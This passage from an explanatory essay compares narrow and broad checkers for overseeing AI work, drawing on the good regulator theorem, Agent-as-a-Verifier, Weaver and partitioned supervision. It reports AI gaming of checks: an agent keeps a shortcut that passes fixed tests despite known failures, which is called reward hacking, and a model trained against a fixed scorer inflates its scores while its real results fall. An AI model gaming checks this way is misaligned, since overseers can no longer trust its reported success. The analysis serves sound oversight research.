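The second theorem comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. The title suggests that an overseer must contain a model of whatever it oversees, which for a general AI system would have to be very broad. The theorem itself is narrower:

The simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of the system's states.

"Optimal" means that the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are. "Simplest" means that the regulator doesn't vary its responses when the variation makes no difference. The proof is short:

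1. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes.
2. If it shifted towards whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would become more predictable.
3. So it wasn't optimal after all. An optimal regulator always gets the same outcome from the same state.
4. If several responses to a state give that outcome, the regulator can settle on one of them. Its response then depends only on the state.

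Conant and Ashby call this dependence a model. By that definition, a checker that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one is a model of the system it checks, although it has only two responses. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator could copy its input and still count as a model. He adds that Conant and Ashby's proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, likewise argues that the definition is too permissive to show that models are necessary.

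Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the 1970 proof doesn't establish the claim in its title. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having and updating beliefs about its surroundings. Those beliefs may be trivial, so this theorem doesn't require a broad overseer either.

Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must build a model. It has to make the best possible decisions, receive its information in stages, and store no more of it than necessary. The later information must also be able to present it with many different problems, so that anything it learned earlier might matter. An overseer that watches an agent all day and must then judge whatever the agent proposes, such as a payment or a code change, comes close to meeting these conditions because it can't know in advance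 what it will need to remember. A citation lookup is far from meeting them because it receives all its information at once and always performs the same check.

Even then, the theorem concerns only optimal regulators, and an overseer can be useful without being optimal. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a test of how much of an instruction a language-model judge needs. The result of a feedback loop built on the judge was −0.120 when the judge was given none of the instruction's constraints, +0.042 when it was given 63% of them, and +0.048 when it was given all of them. Giving the judge 63% of the constraints therefore produced nearly all of the improvement.

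### A hundred errors

Neither theorem establishes how many narrow checkers are enough, but a numerical example can help. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors that matter. A narrow checker covers 30 of them and catches 95% of those, or 28.5 on average, so used alone it leaves 71.5. A broad checker can test for all 100 but catches only 60%, so used alone it leaves 40 on average.

Now suppose the organisation uses both, and that they miss errors independently. The broad checker misses 28 of the 70 errors outside the narrow checker's coverage. It also misses 12 of the 30 inside, but the narrow checker catches 95% of those 12, which leaves 0.6. Together they leave 28.6, or about 29. In general:

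share of errors left = share the broad checker misses × (1 − coverage × detection within coverage)

The table varies the narrow checker's coverage and keeps the other figures fixed.

| Errors the narrow checker covers | Left by the narrow checker alone | Left by both |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5 | 36.2 |
| 30 | 71.5 | 28.6 |
| 60 | 43.0 | 17.2 |
| 90 | 14.5 | 5.8 |

Used alone, the narrow checker catches more errors than the broad one if it covers more than about 63 of them. Below that, perfecting the narrow checker achieves little. If it covers 30 errors and the organisation uses both checkers, raising its detection rate from 95% to 100% catches 0.6 more errors, while raising the broad checker's rate from 60% to 70% catches about seven more.

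Several narrow checkers can replace the broad one only if they cover different errors. Out of 100 errors, three checkers that each cover a separate 30 would leave an average of 14.5 uncaught. If each covered a random 30, their coverage would overlap and they would leave about 37. If all three covered the same 30, 70 would remain even if they caught every error they covered.

The broad checker may also be best at catching the errors that the narrow one covers. Suppose it catches 27 of those 30 errors and 33 of the other 70, still 60 in total. Then the two checkers together leave about 37 errors, only slightly fewer than the 40 that the broad checker leaves alone. If the broad checker instead catches 6 of the 30 and 54 of the 70, the two together leave about 17.

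False alarms also accumulate if any one checker can block an answer. Ten checkers that each wrongly flag 1% of correct answers will together flag almost 10%, assuming their false alarms are independent. At 5% each, they will flag about 40%.

### Letting language models choose the checks

An organisation that combines checks also has to decide which ones a particular piece of work needs. In the system that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, describe, language models make that decision and an ordinary program computes the verdict. It checks the work of AI agents as follows:

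1. One model breaks the agent's work into claims. Another lists what the task requires without seeing the work, so the agent can't redefine success as whatever it managed to do.
2. A critic attacks the list. It looks for a situation in which every check would pass although the work was wrong, or in which a check would reject correct work.
3. For each requirement, a model proposes a way to test it, such as running a program, inspecting a file or using a proof tool. A second model carries out the test and a third reviews the evidence.
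4. The program applies fixed rules to the results. A decisive failure on an essential requirement refutes the work, while a check that nobody could run prevents full approval. No language model can award a pass.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 89 command-line tasks, with five recorded attempts at each. The choice of attempt could affect the result on only the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. The system got credit on 30 of these. The same language model got credit on 24 when it scored transcripts of the attempts instead. The strongest published scorer, which used a different model, got credit on about 28.

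The scorer gave 139 of 180 attempts a score between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided its choice. But the comparison may overstate the new system's advantage, because a tie at the top counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed. Someone who had to pick one of them would sometimes pick a failure. The new system also took tens of minutes to check one attempt, while the scorer took seconds for each comparison.

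The system can find faults that fixed tests miss. One task asked for a program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector faster than a standard library does. An agent wrote a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that failed on some very large numbers because of rounding. The program passed the benchmark's correctness tests, which used only one fixed matrix for each size. Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one on which the program failed, a test that anyone can rerun. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. The fault may have begun as an ordinary rounding bug, but the agent kept the shortcut even though its own testing had revealed a failure in the two-by-two case.

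The failures show which parts still depend on the language model. On two of the six tasks the system got wrong, it approved a failed attempt because it had compared the agent's work with files the agent had changed. On two others, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read an instruction too literally. One of these tasks named three software packages to use, and the system objected when the agent also imported a standard part of the programming language. On the last two, it couldn't run the decisive checks.

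Sun and colleagues then repeated some of the judgements with a stronger model in every role. In one case, the weaker model had to check whether a document was the fifth most similar to a query, but it relied on the agent's own ranking, which was wrong. The stronger model gave only partial approval there. But it made the same mistakes as the weaker model about which files to trust and how literally to read the instructions. The researchers conclude that these problems "demand a deeper understanding of the task itself". They had picked cases with known errors, so the comparison doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

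When an agent could use the system while working, it solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. That took about ten times as long, and the researchers didn't test the agent with the extra time but no verifier.

### Pooling judges that are often wrong

Another way to combine checkers is to give them all the same question and pool their scores. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, pooled 33 open models, some general language models and others trained to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B attempted each question 100 times, and the pool picked one attempt. The questions came from four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

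Averaging ten highly rated scoring models with equal weights worked badly. It chose a correct answer 69.1% of the time, barely more than the 68.4% Llama achieved on its first attempt. Taking Llama's most common answer gave 72.2%. The researchers' method, Weaver, gives more weight to more accurate judges and reached 87.7%. A perfect judge would have reached 91.9%.

Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy with very few correct answers to compare against. It does this from how often the judges agree. In a simplified case, let each judge be equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and let their mistakes be independent. If two judges have accuracies a and b, then:

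(2a − 1) × (2b − 1) = 2 × rate of agreement − 1

Suppose judges A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, where a is A's accuracy, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C, without anyone looking up the correct answers.

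Weaver relies on a similar assumption of independence. Judges that share mistakes agree more often than their accuracy would explain, so the method can overrate them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each extra judge added less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

Weaver shows that combining a pool of weak judges can produce a much better one, but these judges were general rather than narrow. The researchers then trained a narrower model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate the pool's scores on a given set of questions. It kept about 98% of the pool's accuracy while using a tiny fraction of the compute. So a small, specialised checker could do the job after broader models had provided the scores to train it on.

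### Specialists who judge only their own field

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) studied narrow overseers in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. They imagine questions that no single expert can answer, such as a diagnosis that might belong to any of several branches of medicine. Each possible answer has its own specialist, who can say only whether that answer is right. A cardiologist might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

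For each question, the organisers pick a specialist at random. When the specialist says no, they record whether the AI system had avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. If there are K possible answers and q is the share of those questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer, then:

estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

The formula can estimate a system's accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers, because a wrong answer to a question with K options has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the one that the specialist ruled out. For example, if a system avoids the ruled-out answer on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

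Labels that only rule out an answer provide weaker evidence than ordinary labels, so the organisers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to reach the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the system's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy. On a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, estimates based only on ruled-out answers varied widely for this reason.

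The method is better at measuring how often a system is wrong than at identifying which answers are wrong. When the system gets a four-option question wrong, a randomly chosen specialist exposes the mistake only if they cover either the system's answer or the right one. The chance of that is one in two, and with 16 options it falls to one in eight. Asking every specialist would expose every mistake if they were all reliable. Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists from existing answer keys, so the simulated specialists never made mistakes.

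Somebody also has to write the list of options and match each one to a field. If the patient has a disease that isn't on the list, every specialist will correctly say no. If they assume the list is complete, as the formula does, nobody will look for the missing disease.

### What selection and training do to a checker

Detection rates come from a particular batch of work, and they can change once a system's output depends on the checker. A common arrangement is to let a model keep trying until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of being right, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share w of wrong ones. Then:

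share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × w)

If the model is right 10% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers, 69% of the accepted answers are right. On harder questions, where the model is right 1% of the time, that falls to 17%. More attempts make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't raise the share of accepted answers that are right.

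Developers may instead generate a fixed number of answers and keep the one with the highest score. Malireddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analysed this with a simple model in which quality and score both follow bell curves. If their correlation is ρ and there are N answers, then:

expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × expected highest score among N

Quality and scores here are in standard deviations from the average. The best of 16 scores is typically about 1.8 above average, so if a checker's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the answer it picks is typically about 0.9 above average in quality. That checker would need to choose among about 31 answers to do as well as a perfect checker choosing among four.

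In this model, more answers always help, though slowly. Real checkers can do worse, because an answer may score highly for features that fool them. Malireddy and Karmakar generated short programs and had a learned checker score them by their surface features, without running them. The average true score was 0.08 for one random program. It peaked when the checker chose among about 512 programs, then fell to only 0.10 at 2,048. A checker that ran the programs reached 0.83. With a larger set of possible programs, the surface-feature checker's results levelled off instead of getting worse, and a stronger learned checker's results kept improving up to 4,096 programs.

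They also tested language models that judged code by reading it. As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the weaker judge's choices fell from 84% to 73% of the quality that perfect selection would have achieved. The stronger judge's choices fell from 86% to 82%, which could have been chance. None of the code was written to deceive the judges, but the most overrated of 32 attempts scored on average 0.53 higher with the weaker judge than in real tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

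Training against a checker had a larger effect. When Malireddy and Karmakar trained a model to get high scores from a fixed learned scorer, its scores rose but its results in real tests fell by 90%. When they updated the scorer with real results for 10% of the work, the model had six times as much real success. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept.

A narrow checker that never makes a mistake within its coverage can have the same problem. In the example of 100 errors, the narrow checker covers 30. If developers train the system until that checker finds nothing, and the system still makes 100 errors, all of them lie outside the narrow checker's coverage. Only the broad checker can then catch any of them, and it misses 40, whereas the two checkers together used to miss 29.

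### Whether choosing the checks is a broad job

Narrow checks amount to a reliable overseer of a piece of work only if passing all of them guarantees what people care about:

check 1 passes and check 2 passes and … ⇒ the work is acceptable

None of the checks tests this statement. Judging whether it is true takes medical knowledge for the Pelsorin paragraph and legal knowledge for a brief. If an overseer handles whatever people ask a general AI system, whoever chooses its checks needs some understanding of every subject that comes up. The mistakes that persisted with the stronger model in Agent-as-a-Verifier are consistent with this, since they came from misunderstanding what the task required.

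That evidence is suggestive at best. Sun and colleagues changed how capable the model was, not how many subjects it covered, and none of these studies compared a broad chooser with a narrow one. Choosing is also easy in some cases. A program can use a simple pattern to recognise a legal citation and send it to the lookup. In Yin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the AI system's answer names a field, so a program with no medical knowledge could send each answer to the right specialist. In mathematics, a proof kernel can check that a set of smaller results implies a theorem, once someone has stated the theorem correctly.

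People can also choose the checks in advance. The designer of the shop's refund guard had to think about how refunds go wrong, but the guard only compares numbers. This works while the job stays the same. If the shop starts selling gift cards, a customer could buy one, spend it and then ask for a refund on the card. The refund would match the order and go to the original payment card, so the guard would allow it until someone who understood gift cards added a rule.
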